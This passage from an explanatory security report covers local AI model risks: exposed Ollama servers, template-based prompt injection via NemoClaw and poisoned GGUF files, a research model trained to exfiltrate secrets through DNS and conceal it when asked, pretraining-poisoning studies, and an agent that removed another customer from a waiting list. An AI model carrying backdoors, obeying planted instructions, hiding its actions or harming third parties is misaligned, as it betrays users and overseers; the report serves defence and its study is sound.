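The owner's bill can be larger if the server is linked to a paid account. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one "cloud" model, which runs on Ollama's servers instead of the owner's machine. If the owner has signed in, a stranger may be able to use that account. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many owners had signed in, and it found no confirmed abuse. Even without an intruder, prompts to a cloud model leave the user's machine, although the program is known for running models locally.

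A stranger can also copy, delete and add models, and can sometimes read the standing instructions an owner has saved with a model. But these functions don't return what other people have typed. If the purchasing manager's firm left only Ollama open, a stranger could use its model but would not see the confidential contract.

The contract is at much greater risk if the firm has also left open a program that searches its documents and passes them to the model. SentinelLABS points out that an outsider could then ask for a summary of the project roadmap. Rapid7 found embedding models, which such programs use to search, on 28% of the open servers, and suspects that many are connected to internal documents.

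**Connected tools** are harder to count. Over 48% of the hosts in SentinelLABS's scan advertised tool calling, but Ollama's "tools" label means only that a model can request tools. A stranger who connects directly to Ollama doesn't necessarily reach the software that carries out those requests. SentinelLABS describes these hosts as able to run code and contact other systems, which probably overstates the danger. The 48% is better read as an upper limit on the share of hosts connected to working tools.

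Rapid7 found evidence of intruders in the servers' lists of models, which show anything a stranger adds. It found odd labels such as "zzvitals-beacon" on 3,091 servers, and models loaded from a bare IP address on 1,817. An attacker who makes a server fetch a model from an address they control learns that the server accepts commands from strangers and can make outside connections. Some labels dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not checked the lists for five months.

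On 55 servers, entries contained coded paths to files, including password files and cloud settings. The paths show which files the intruders wanted, but Rapid7 could not establish whether they got them.

### Planting instructions through the owner's browser

A stranger may be able to alter a local model even if the server isn't open to the whole internet. In August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, software for running AI agents. When NemoClaw used Ollama on a Windows machine, NemoClaw's set-up left Ollama's API open beyond that machine. A malicious web page could then reach Ollama through the user's browser (The Hacker News, *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*, 2026).

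The page could rewrite the model's chat template, the text that arranges each conversation before the model reads it. Cross (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, explains that instructions hidden there affect every later conversation and are invisible to the agent software. The user needs to visit the page only once, whereas in an ordinary indirect prompt injection the hostile text has to enter the context window each time.

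Ollama has a check that is meant to reject requests from unfamiliar websites, but the attack can bypass it only when Ollama accepts connections from other machines. The default setting would have prevented the attack, but another program's setup changed that setting.

### Flaws that let outsiders read memory or run code

So far the stranger has used only functions that Ollama offers to everyone who can connect, but software flaws can let an attacker do more. The table lists some of the main flaws, with their numbers in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. Servers with the Probllama flaw, which dates from 2024, were still online in 2026. The last row concerns llama.cpp, another widely used program for running models locally.

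| Flaw | What it could allow | Version with the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probllama, CVE-2024-37032 | Running code on the server | Ollama 0.1.34 |
| CVE-2025-51471 | Exposure of an access token, which works like a temporary password | Ollama 0.6.8 |
| CVE-2025-63389 | Bypassing authentication | Ollama 0.12.4 |
| Bleeding Llama, CVE-2026-7482 | Reading the server's memory | Ollama 0.17.1 |
| CVE-2026-137567 | Crashing the server or running code on it | llama.cpp build b12658 |

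Bleeding Llama matters most for privacy, because the memory could contain other users' conversations and passwords for other services. An outsider who exploited the flaw could have read part of the purchasing manager's contract if the model had just processed it. Cyera, the company that found the flaw, estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet, according to NewMaxx (2026). This estimate is far above every one-day count in the earlier table, so it should be treated with caution.

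The llama.cpp flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but it affects only an optional component that spreads a model's work over several machines (Faisal, 2026, *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*). Someone who runs a model on one laptop probably doesn't use that component.

Two other flaws, CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249, were in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows. The updater did not properly verify what it installed, which could let an attacker's code run silently every time the user logged in.

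### The model that Chrome installs

Some people have a local model without having set one up. Google's Chrome browser can install Gemini Nano, a small model, on computers that are powerful enough. In *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* (November 2026), the security company TrendAI reported that Chrome does this without asking, and that any secure (HTTPS) website can then run the model with no consent prompt, no sign that it is in use and no limit on how often.

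Google's documentation supports much of this. Chrome may download models in the background so that features such as writing help and scam warnings stay ready, according to help text in *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome*, a guide on a Windows forum. Websites gained access to the model in Chrome 148, and Google's *The Prompt API* explains that a site's first use can also trigger the download. The computer needs either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or at least 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores.

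According to MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, a website can start a session with the model only if the user has recently interacted with the page. This stops a page in a forgotten tab from starting one, but it isn't consent, since a person who clicks to close a cookie notice doesn't know that the click also lets the page start a session.

A site that runs the model uses the visitor's processor and electricity, but this doesn't give it access to the visitor's data. As documented, the Prompt API lets a page send its own text to Gemini Nano and read the reply, with no way to request the visitor's files, passwords or other tabs. A site can also check whether the model is available, which reveals a little about the computer's hardware. This is a much smaller exposure than an open document-search program or a server with Bleeding Llama.

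The arrangement can help privacy, because a site could summarise a visitor's text without sending it to a model provider. The visitor still has to trust the site, which can send the text to its own server.

TrendAI's complaint about consent is fair, and Google could have designed this differently. Opera's preview of a similar feature asks for permission for each site (Vargas, 2026, *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop*). Chrome users can turn off "On-device AI" in the System section of Settings, which also deletes the model, according to Android Authority. Deleting the model frees about 4 GB, but AI features that don't depend on it may keep running, so this is not a way to stop Chrome from sending data to Google.

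### Who has to find and fix the problem

Microsoft's customers didn't have to install anything to fix EchoLeak, but the owner of an Ollama server has to learn that a flaw exists, install the new version and check whether anyone used the flaw first. Even an attentive owner could have been unaware of Bleeding Llama when Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, because the release notes did not identify it as a security update and Cyera did not publish the flaw until 5 May.

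Few exposed servers get updates. For each of five security fixes, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses of servers running older versions. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% had installed the fix and were still open at the same address, while between 30% and 65% had disappeared from the scan. Some owners of the missing servers may have closed them, so the 2.9% describes only servers that stayed exposed, not everyone who runs Ollama.

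The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024, which has the Probllama flaw. Some of those servers may be decoys, since a researcher trying to attract attackers would imitate an old version with a well-known flaw.

Hosting companies could help by sending warnings about exposed models. Ten companies accounted for 47% of the exposure that Xu and colleagues observed, so warnings from those ten could reach nearly half of it.

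Paying a provider moves this work to specialists, but the customer then depends on them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that attackers had stolen prompts from three companies that host models. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such companies, then removed 125 endpoints from its list of endpoints eligible for zero data retention. A promise not to store prompts doesn't protect them from an intruder who can copy them as they arrive. Customers couldn't have prevented that theft by changing settings on their own computers, whereas the owner of a local server can close most of the gaps described here.

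| Exposure | Check or setting that would have closed it |
| --- | --- |
| Ollama open to the internet | Ask the server for its model list from another network, such as a phone's. If a list comes back, even an empty one, the server is open; return it to the default address |
| Ollama open through Docker | Publish the API only to the machine's own address, 127.0.0.1 |
| Strangers loading models from their own addresses | An allow-list of the model libraries the server may contact |
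| Strangers using the owner's cloud account | Turn off cloud models if nobody needs them |
| NemoClaw's set-up | After installing any software that uses Ollama, check which address Ollama listens on |
| Bleeding Llama | Install Ollama 0.17.1 or later |
| Websites running Chrome's model | Turn off "On-device AI" |

The first check can miss a server that is open on another port or through IPv6, the newer address system. An office that needs to share a model can put it behind a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only approved devices, or behind a web server that requires a login. Cornelißen warns that the web-server example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so the owner has to add the login.

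Owners should also compare the model list with what they installed. If it includes a model they can't account for, Rapid7 advises treating the whole server as compromised. Deleting that model isn't enough, because whoever added it may have made other changes. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the server, saving its logs, replacing every password and key it could read, and then rebuilding it.

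## Model files that carry hidden behaviour

A local model still came from somebody else, even if strangers can't reach it and it reads nothing they have written. The download may include a program that attacks the computer. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may contain a behaviour that somebody planted. If an organisation has trained the model on its own records, the model may also repeat them to an employee who isn't allowed to see them.

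### Malicious programs packed with models

Hugging Face is the largest public library of AI models. Some of its files use pickle, an older format that can run code as soon as a program loads the file. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the weights, but *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle models were still common and that their monthly downloads were rising.

An attacker can also ask the user to run a program. In May 2026, a Hugging Face page copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and told visitors to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched malware that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The page reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks someone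 almost certainly inflated these numbers, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the page, but nobody has published how many people ran the script.

A November case involved GGUF, the format that Ollama and similar programs use. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model pages and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads. Two of them had a Windows remote-control program attached to the end of the file, which the software that runs models never reads. Their uploader later changed the chat template so that the model would begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted this command into Windows would start the hidden program.

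The other three models targeted agents. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added an instruction to download and run a script, addressed to any agent that could run commands (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026).

Loading any of the five files did no harm by itself, and copies of the first two models downloaded before 26 November lack the command. The number of infected computers is therefore unknown, and the "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads. Hugging Face had disabled all five pages by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads.

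Someone who breaks into a model library could do more damage than someone who uploads a bad file to it. In July 2026 an attacker used an autonomous AI agent to break into Hugging Face and steal internal credentials. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### What screening catches

In 2025 Hugging Face was the only major model library with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Scanners work best on code that runs when a program loads the file. *DITTO* (2026), a new scanner for pickle files, caught all 92 malicious models in its test. The researchers chose those models themselves, so a new kind of attack might still evade it. The researchers had already found one way to hide code that existing scanners didn't track.

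Hugging Face's scanner misses some malicious files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) lists at least ten malicious models that it had not flagged. None had been downloaded, and eight came from one account and had "pickle-scanner-bypass" in their names, so they look like tests of the scanner. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reported that the scanner also gave no warning about a fake model that an AI agent uploaded in November to steal credentials. The agent's previous upload had run on the agent's own machine and leaked its keys. Hugging Face disabled the account's pages the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of any other victim.

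Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the GGUF files with the hidden Windows program. Düzgün has released a free tool that detects such files by checking the chat template and looking for extra data after the weights. The Safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but models in that format still come with chat templates that an attacker could alter.

All these tools look for suspicious code, text or data around the weights. They can't tell from the weights how the model will behave.

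### A model trained to steal

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, built a model that steals data even though its file contains no malicious code. Both work at JFrog, which sells tools for checking software. They further trained Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, to act at the start of any conversation in which it could run commands. The model then read a secret, such as a password for another service, from its environment's settings, sent the secret out, and answered the user's question as usual.

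The secret left through DNS, the system that turns website names into IP addresses. Networks that block other traffic often still allow DNS, and Check Point used the same route to leak data from ChatGPT's code environment.

The researchers tested the model with a fake secret in 45 combinations of software format and computer set-up. None of the prompts was malicious. In one run, the user just asked for the capital of France.

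| Situation | Tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model could run commands and reach the network | 25 | It sent the secret every time |
| The secret or the program for DNS lookups was missing | 10 | Nothing left the machine |
| The model could run commands, but the machine was offline | 5 | The command failed and nothing left |
| The model could not run commands | 5 | It did not try |

The original Qwen3 model never attempted the theft in 24 comparison runs. Telling the altered model not to run unrequested commands did not prevent the theft in any of 20 trials. In ten trials where the researchers asked the altered model what it had run, it never revealed the theft. It also passed all 12 of a short set of ordinary chat and coding tasks, while the original passed 11.

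The researchers then put the model behind a firewall that blocked everything except DNS. The secret still got out in five of the six software formats they tested. When they also limited DNS lookups to an allow-list of names, the model still tried to send the secret, but none of it got out.

The researchers trained this model to steal data, so the 25 out of 25 result doesn't show how often downloaded models do so. They also tested only one model, with one agent program and a few opening messages. Checking a new model by chatting with it could still miss this kind of behaviour, because this model behaves normally until it can run commands. Checking each command before it runs could help. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a study of a similar attack in which a monitor of this kind caught every tested theft, with false alarms in 1.73% of cases.

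### Poisoned training data

Haryati and Zychlinski controlled the last stage of their model's training. But developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so an outsider may be able to influence a model just by publishing web pages. Researchers call this data poisoning.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

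At every model size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, but 100 were not. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The planted behaviour was very limited. Anthropic calls it "low-stakes" and notes that earlier researchers found more complex behaviours harder to plant. The study also didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the study doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

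A follow-up from October 2026 tested a more dangerous behaviour, issuing a command that would download and run an attacker's script. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted this behaviour in three small models by poisoning 0.1% of their initial training data. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents, and the behaviour survived.

The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. When the request contained a certain kind of ordinary file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once for 92.7% of requests. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent read, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

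This took far more poisoned text than the gibberish did. The 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 short documents, roughly 240 times as much text as Souly's 250 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that a harmful action is much harder to plant than gibberish.

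The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections, using archived pages to avoid posting on real sites. They estimated that a comment an attacker tried to plant on a random page would have a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting.

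Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. The models came to prefer that company. Later training on clean data weakened the effect, leaving about 40% of it in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

In Hu's experiments, by contrast, larger models were easier to poison. The difference may come from the behaviour planted, since a preference between companies is unlike a fixed command. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity also depends on how far its training has progressed. Results from these small models do not yet show how vulnerable the largest ones are.

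All these experiments used models that the researchers had poisoned themselves, so they are not evidence that any public model contains such behaviour. Hosted models are also trained on web data, so the risk doesn't depend on where the model runs.

### What isolation prevents

Isolation stops hidden behaviour from sending data out, but it doesn't make the model's answers trustworthy.

| What is hidden | On an isolated machine | On a networked machine |
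| --- | --- | --- |
| A malicious program in the download | It can damage or change files but can't send them anywhere | It can also send out what it finds |
| A behaviour that steals data | It has no network route out | It can succeed if the model can run commands or the chat window loads outside images |
| A behaviour that distorts answers | It still works | It still works |

An ordinary laptop with Wi-Fi belongs in the last column, even though people often call a model that runs on one "local". A model like Haryati and Zychlinski's could send out a password from the laptop if the owner let the model run commands.

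Suppose the purchasing manager compares the two suppliers on an isolated machine, using a model that someone has trained to favour the current supplier. The contract and the prices stay private, but the recommendation is biased. This bias may be harder to trace than one caused by a planted web page, because the documents contain nothing suspicious. Checking the figures against the originals would catch a false price, but not necessarily a slanted judgement about which supplier is more reliable.

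Hidden behaviour can also cause harm beyond an isolated machine through the model's output. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) showed that a model could learn a planted string of up to 100 characters and reproduce it exactly after a trigger. The string could be a link or code. If an employee copies that code to a networked computer and runs it, isolating the model does not protect that computer. The paper advises users to treat everything a model writes as untrusted.

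### When a tuned model reveals records to colleagues

If an organisation tunes a model, which means training it further, on private records, the model may memorise some passages. Suppose the purchasing manager's firm tunes a model on all its contracts and personnel letters, and lets the whole office use it. A clerk who has no right to open the supplier's contract could ask for the unit price, or type the first half of a clause and let the model complete it.

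An assistant that searches documents can avoid leaking restricted information by checking which files each user may open and adding only those to the context window. A tuned model can't make the same check, because every user gets the same weights. It could therefore leak information whenever its training records include something that some of its users aren't allowed to read. Telling the model to keep such information secret is a weak safeguard, since a user can reword the question.

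The model is most likely to memorise text that appears many times, such as an account number printed on every invoice. It may also invent a plausible price that the clerk might not be able to distinguish from a real one.

Isolating a chatbot doesn't stop it from revealing restricted records it was tuned on to a colleague inside the firm who isn't allowed to see them. It is safer to leave those records out of the tuning data and have the chatbot look them up, with a check on the user's permissions. Otherwise, the firm needs a separate model for each group of people with the same access.

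The tuned file also needs as much protection as the records used to tune it, because a stranger who copied it from an exposed server would get whatever it had memorised. The original model can also put those records at risk. Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2024 research showing that an attacker can prepare a model to capture the data that someone later uses to tune it.

If the firm later has to delete a letter, the reliable way is to tune the original model again without that letter and then delete every copy of the previously tuned version.

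## Choosing a setting: published advice applied to three users

Security agencies' advice on AI tools focuses mostly on outsiders who plant text for an assistant to read, while privacy groups' advice focuses mostly on the company that runs the assistant. Someone who follows only one set of advice may end up with a well-guarded assistant whose provider keeps every chat, or with a private model that strangers can manipulate.

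### What the security agencies advise

Because developers may never eliminate prompt injection, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned buyers in December 2025 about claims that a product can "stop" it. He recommended fixed rules that limit what the system can do, and suggested that a language model may not suit the task if the organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

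He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain gave stricter advice in May. Their joint paper, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. In one of its invented scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Because these actions come from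 a trusted agent, they look normal in the logs.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August, after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The same month, the NCSC issued interim advice for organisations, which formal guidance will replace. It recommends blocking an agent's network access by default, giving it short-lived login details, and being able to stop it immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

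OWASP's 2026 list of risks again puts prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which is giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten if OWASP ranked risks only by recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims rarely noticed. For disclosure of sensitive information, the experts' ranking and the incident record agree closely, which is a good reason to deal first with what people share.

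The agencies and OWASP agree on the main point. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access and do.

### Where the privacy groups differ

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists, tells them not to upload anything they wouldn't want the provider to see. For sensitive work, it suggests an end-to-end encrypted service or a local model. Privacy Guides' *AI Chat* says a local model lets people share sensitive information "without worry". That claim is too strong, because Ollama's search tool could send text from a user's documents to an attacker. Privacy Guides also says people who download from Ollama's own library needn't check models themselves, but a copy of a malicious file turned up there in November.

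The foundation considers prompt injection fairly well contained in stand-alone chatbots because they don't connect to outside systems. That is reasonable for a chatbot without tools, but it no longer applies to ChatGPT with web search and connected apps.

The two kinds of advice conflict most clearly over logs. David C recommends recording enough to spot an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. The privacy groups want as few copies as possible. An organisation can partly satisfy both by keeping its own logs for a limited time and choosing a provider that keeps none, but its logs then need as much protection as the original files.

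### What isolation costs

The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by checking when a hosted model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which the hosted model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

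Other estimates are similar. In May the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months. Mozilla also concludes that either kind of model can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The underlying measure counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, so the work still needs checking.

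Few people can run these models, though. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, puts the hardware at about 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) and the power demand at nearly 45 kilowatts. Moonshot's hosted version costs $15 per million output tokens. For the price of the hardware, a customer could buy about 160 billion tokens, or more than 200 million answers of 500 words, not counting the charge for reading prompts.

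字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) estimates that GLM-5.2, which has about 753 billion parameters, needs a 1.88 million yuan ($265,000) machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A hospital could afford that but most small firms could not, though smaller models cost less to run.

*Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) reported that a hobbyist ran Kimi K3 on a home-built server with two gaming graphics cards. The server produced 3.11 tokens per second, so a 500-word answer would take about three and a half minutes.

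Ordinary computers can only run much smaller models. Privacy Guides recommends at least 8 GB of memory for a compressed model with 7 billion parameters, 16 GB for 13 billion and 72 GB for 70 billion. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on one gaming card costing under $2,500 could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The estimate is also more than a year old.

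An isolated model also can't search the web, so it will miss most of the recent changes unless the owner copies in the right pages. No provider watches for attacks or repairs the software, so the owner has to install fixes.

### Options between a consumer account and an isolated machine

Several options reduce what a provider can see or keep without requiring an isolated machine.

| Option | What it improves | What stays exposed |
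| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted chatbot without an account | The provider has no named account to attach the chat to | The text, the IP address and anything identifying in the question |
| Business account with zero retention | The provider stores no copy for a court or a buyer to obtain | Readable text while the provider processes it |
| Open-weight model in a private cloud, on servers the organisation rents | No model provider receives the text, and the organisation sets the network rules | The cloud company controls the hardware, and a set-up mistake can open the server to strangers |
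| End-to-end encrypted chatbot | The provider's staff can't normally read the chats | Account details and connection times, the user's own device, and any flaw in the protection |
| Hosted chatbot with anonymised text | The provider doesn't receive names | Details that identify someone in combination |

A model has to work on readable text, so an encrypted service typically decrypts the prompt inside a sealed part of the server's processor, which the provider's staff can't inspect. The user has to trust that the seal works. The Freedom of the Press Foundation gives Confer as an example of such a service.

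Bradshaw suggests replacing names with codes to anonymise a document, and keeping the key outside the chat. He also points out that describing the document may be enough. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula can describe the columns without uploading the payroll.

None of these options makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction. If a business account with zero retention can read the user's mail and open web pages, an attacker can still use it to steal data.

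### Splitting one job into two sessions

The rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads also explains why it helps to split a job into separate sessions. A session that reads the open web takes in text from strangers, so it should contain nothing that a stranger may not see. Any private files should be read in another session that cannot contact anyone.

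As with the purchasing manager's two chats, the user does the web research first, with memory and connectors off, and takes only their notes into the private session. Nothing from that session goes back to the web. If the analysis raises a new question, the user has to start another web session and ask it without the private facts, which is slower than letting one assistant do everything.

A search query can reveal too much even if it doesn't name the patient. The clinic's lawyers would recognise the case from "Time limit for suing over a swab left in a patient at the Millbrook clinic". A useful test is whether the user would mind the other side reading the query.

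The notes may also carry a hidden instruction into the private session, in much the same way that SearchGPT's answers carried instructions into ChatGPT. Typing short notes by hand avoids copying invisible text. If an instruction still gets through, the chatbot can't send the files anywhere as long as the session has no outbound channel. In ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode closes more of these channels than switching off search does.

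### What each user has to protect

| User | Private data | Untrusted content | Possible outbound channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person asking about an illness | Symptoms, test results, medicines, identity | Health sites, forum posts, product pages | Search queries, page requests, images and links in replies |
| Small law firm | Client files, legal advice, case strategy | Documents from the other side, incoming mail, files from clients | Mail and file connectors, search queries, images and links in replies |
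| Hospital | Every patient's records | Referral letters, patients' messages, reports from other clinics | Messages to patients, edits to shared records, search queries, images and links in replies |

### A person asking about an illness

Suppose someone has just learned that they have type 2 diabetes and wants to know about diet and a new drug. A hosted chatbot with search fits best because drug warnings change and the person needs current information. They should use it with no connectors, with memory off, and without an account if the service allows it, and ask in general terms.

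They can have test results explained in a second chat with search off, after removing their name, date of birth and patient number from the results. If their computer has enough memory, a local model can explain the results without sending them to anyone.

For some people, a record of the question would be dangerous, for example if they could lose a job or be prosecuted because of their condition. The EFF notes that police can often obtain stored chats with a subpoena or a search warrant. Those people should use a local model without tools for anything specific to them, and accept that its information may be out of date.

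Patients have no professional duty limiting their choice, but the law may protect them less than they expect. The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and companies that handle records for them. It generally doesn't cover what a patient types into a consumer chatbot, so the chatbot company's privacy policy and other privacy laws matter more.

The provider still receives the question and the IP address. The more serious remaining risk is bad advice, including a recommendation that someone planted using false evidence. A pharmacist or the leaflet in the medicine's box is a more reliable source for a dose than three websites, even if they agree.

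### A small law firm reviewing client files

Suppose four lawyers are defending a builder, and the other side hands over 3,000 pages of letters and invoices. A chatbot on an isolated machine suits the review of these files. The lawyers can research the law with a separate hosted chatbot that can search the web, using questions that contain nothing about the client.

The duty of confidentiality is the main reason to avoid a provider. The US rulings that denied attorney-client privilege to chats with AI tools also denied them work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Bradshaw cites *Munir v Secretary of State for the Home Department* for a similar point in Britain. A firm should therefore check its regulator's rules and its agreement with the client before it sends a file to any provider, even one that promises to store nothing.

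The firm probably can't afford a machine that can run GLM-5.2, but a workstation with enough memory could run a model with 70 billion parameters. The lawyers can test that model on an old case in which they already know which letters mattered. If the model misses too many of those letters, the next choice is a business account with zero retention and no tools, provided the rules and the client allow it.

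The other side wrote many of the documents, and isolation doesn't make them trustworthy. An instruction hidden in white text could make the model describe a damaging letter as routine. The letter wouldn't leak, but the lawyers might never read it. They can limit this risk by giving the model one document per session, so that a hidden instruction can affect only the summary of the document it's in, and by asking for page numbers they can check. A lawyer still has to read anything important, and somebody has to maintain the machine.

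### A hospital assistant for patient records

A doctor might ask whether a patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin. To answer, the assistant must search records that include letters from outside the hospital. The model should run on the hospital's own servers or in a private cloud, with an allow-list that lets it contact only the records system. It should be able to read records but not change them, and open only one patient's file at a time. The chat window should load nothing from outside. For medical reference, the hospital can keep its own copy of approved guidelines and update it regularly.

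The assistant should also check the doctor's permissions on every request. The six agencies warn about systems that check access only once, at start-up. With such a system, a nurse who moved to another ward in the morning could still open the old ward's records that afternoon.

The agencies' guidance concerns agents, which they describe as systems that plan and act without continuous human intervention. It therefore arguably doesn't rule out this assistant, despite the sensitivity of patient records, if the assistant only finds passages for a doctor who has asked a question. The guidance would apply if the assistant also ordered tests or messaged patients. The hospital should leave those actions to staff, not least because a tool that can read patients' messages and also send messages completes the lethal trifecta.

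Data-protection law narrows the choice further. Under HIPAA, a US hospital needs a business associate agreement, a type of contract, with any outside company that handles patient records on its behalf. European and British law treats health data as a special category, so a hospital there needs a specific legal ground for using it, a contract with any company that processes it, and normally a formal risk assessment. A doctor's personal ChatGPT account meets none of these conditions, whatever its privacy settings.

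A false or missing statement in a referral letter can still lead to wrong answers from the assistant. If an outside clinic leaves out a penicillin allergy and the assistant reports none, the doctor may prescribe the drug. Each answer should therefore link to the original passage, and doctors should ask the patient when the assistant finds nothing. Staff can also look up people they have no reason to treat. The hospital needs logs to catch this, and the logs will also contain patient data.

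### Questions for a vendor

The EFF explains that labels such as SOC, ISO or HIPAA compliance can help an organisation judge a company's business product but don't always apply to the consumer version. For agents, DIGIT quotes the NCSC's test that an agent isn't ready for use if an organisation can't "understand, monitor or contain" what it does. A buyer should get the answers to these questions in writing and have the important ones put into the contract.

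| Question | Failure it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Which companies handle our text in readable form, including any that only pass it on? | A theft at a subcontractor, as with the three hosts that OpenRouter dropped |
| What remains after we delete a chat, and who can override the deletion? | Copies kept under a legal exception, as in the New York Times case |
| What happens to our chats if you sell the company or go bankrupt? | A transfer to a new owner without fresh consent, as Character.AI proposed |
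| Can the product put users' own words into web searches? | Prompts that appear in strangers' reports, as in Google Search Console |
| Can we keep outsiders' mail and files away from the model? | A stranger's email in the same context window as internal documents, as in EchoLeak |
| Does the chat window load outside images or run code that the model writes? | A leak that needs no click, as in EchoLeak and Ollama's desktop app |
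| Which destinations can the software contact, and what can someone else do there? | An approved address that an attacker can also use, as in Cowork |
| Do you check each user's permissions at every request? | Records that stay open to staff who have lost the right to see them |
| Can we see what the assistant read and sent, and stop it immediately? | A theft from the provider's servers that leaves no trace in our logs, as in ShadowLeak |
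| How will you tell us that an update fixes a security flaw? | A fix that customers don't know is urgent, as with Bleeding Llama |
| Does your product stop prompt injection? | A vendor that answers "yes" and may have no plan for the attack that succeeds |
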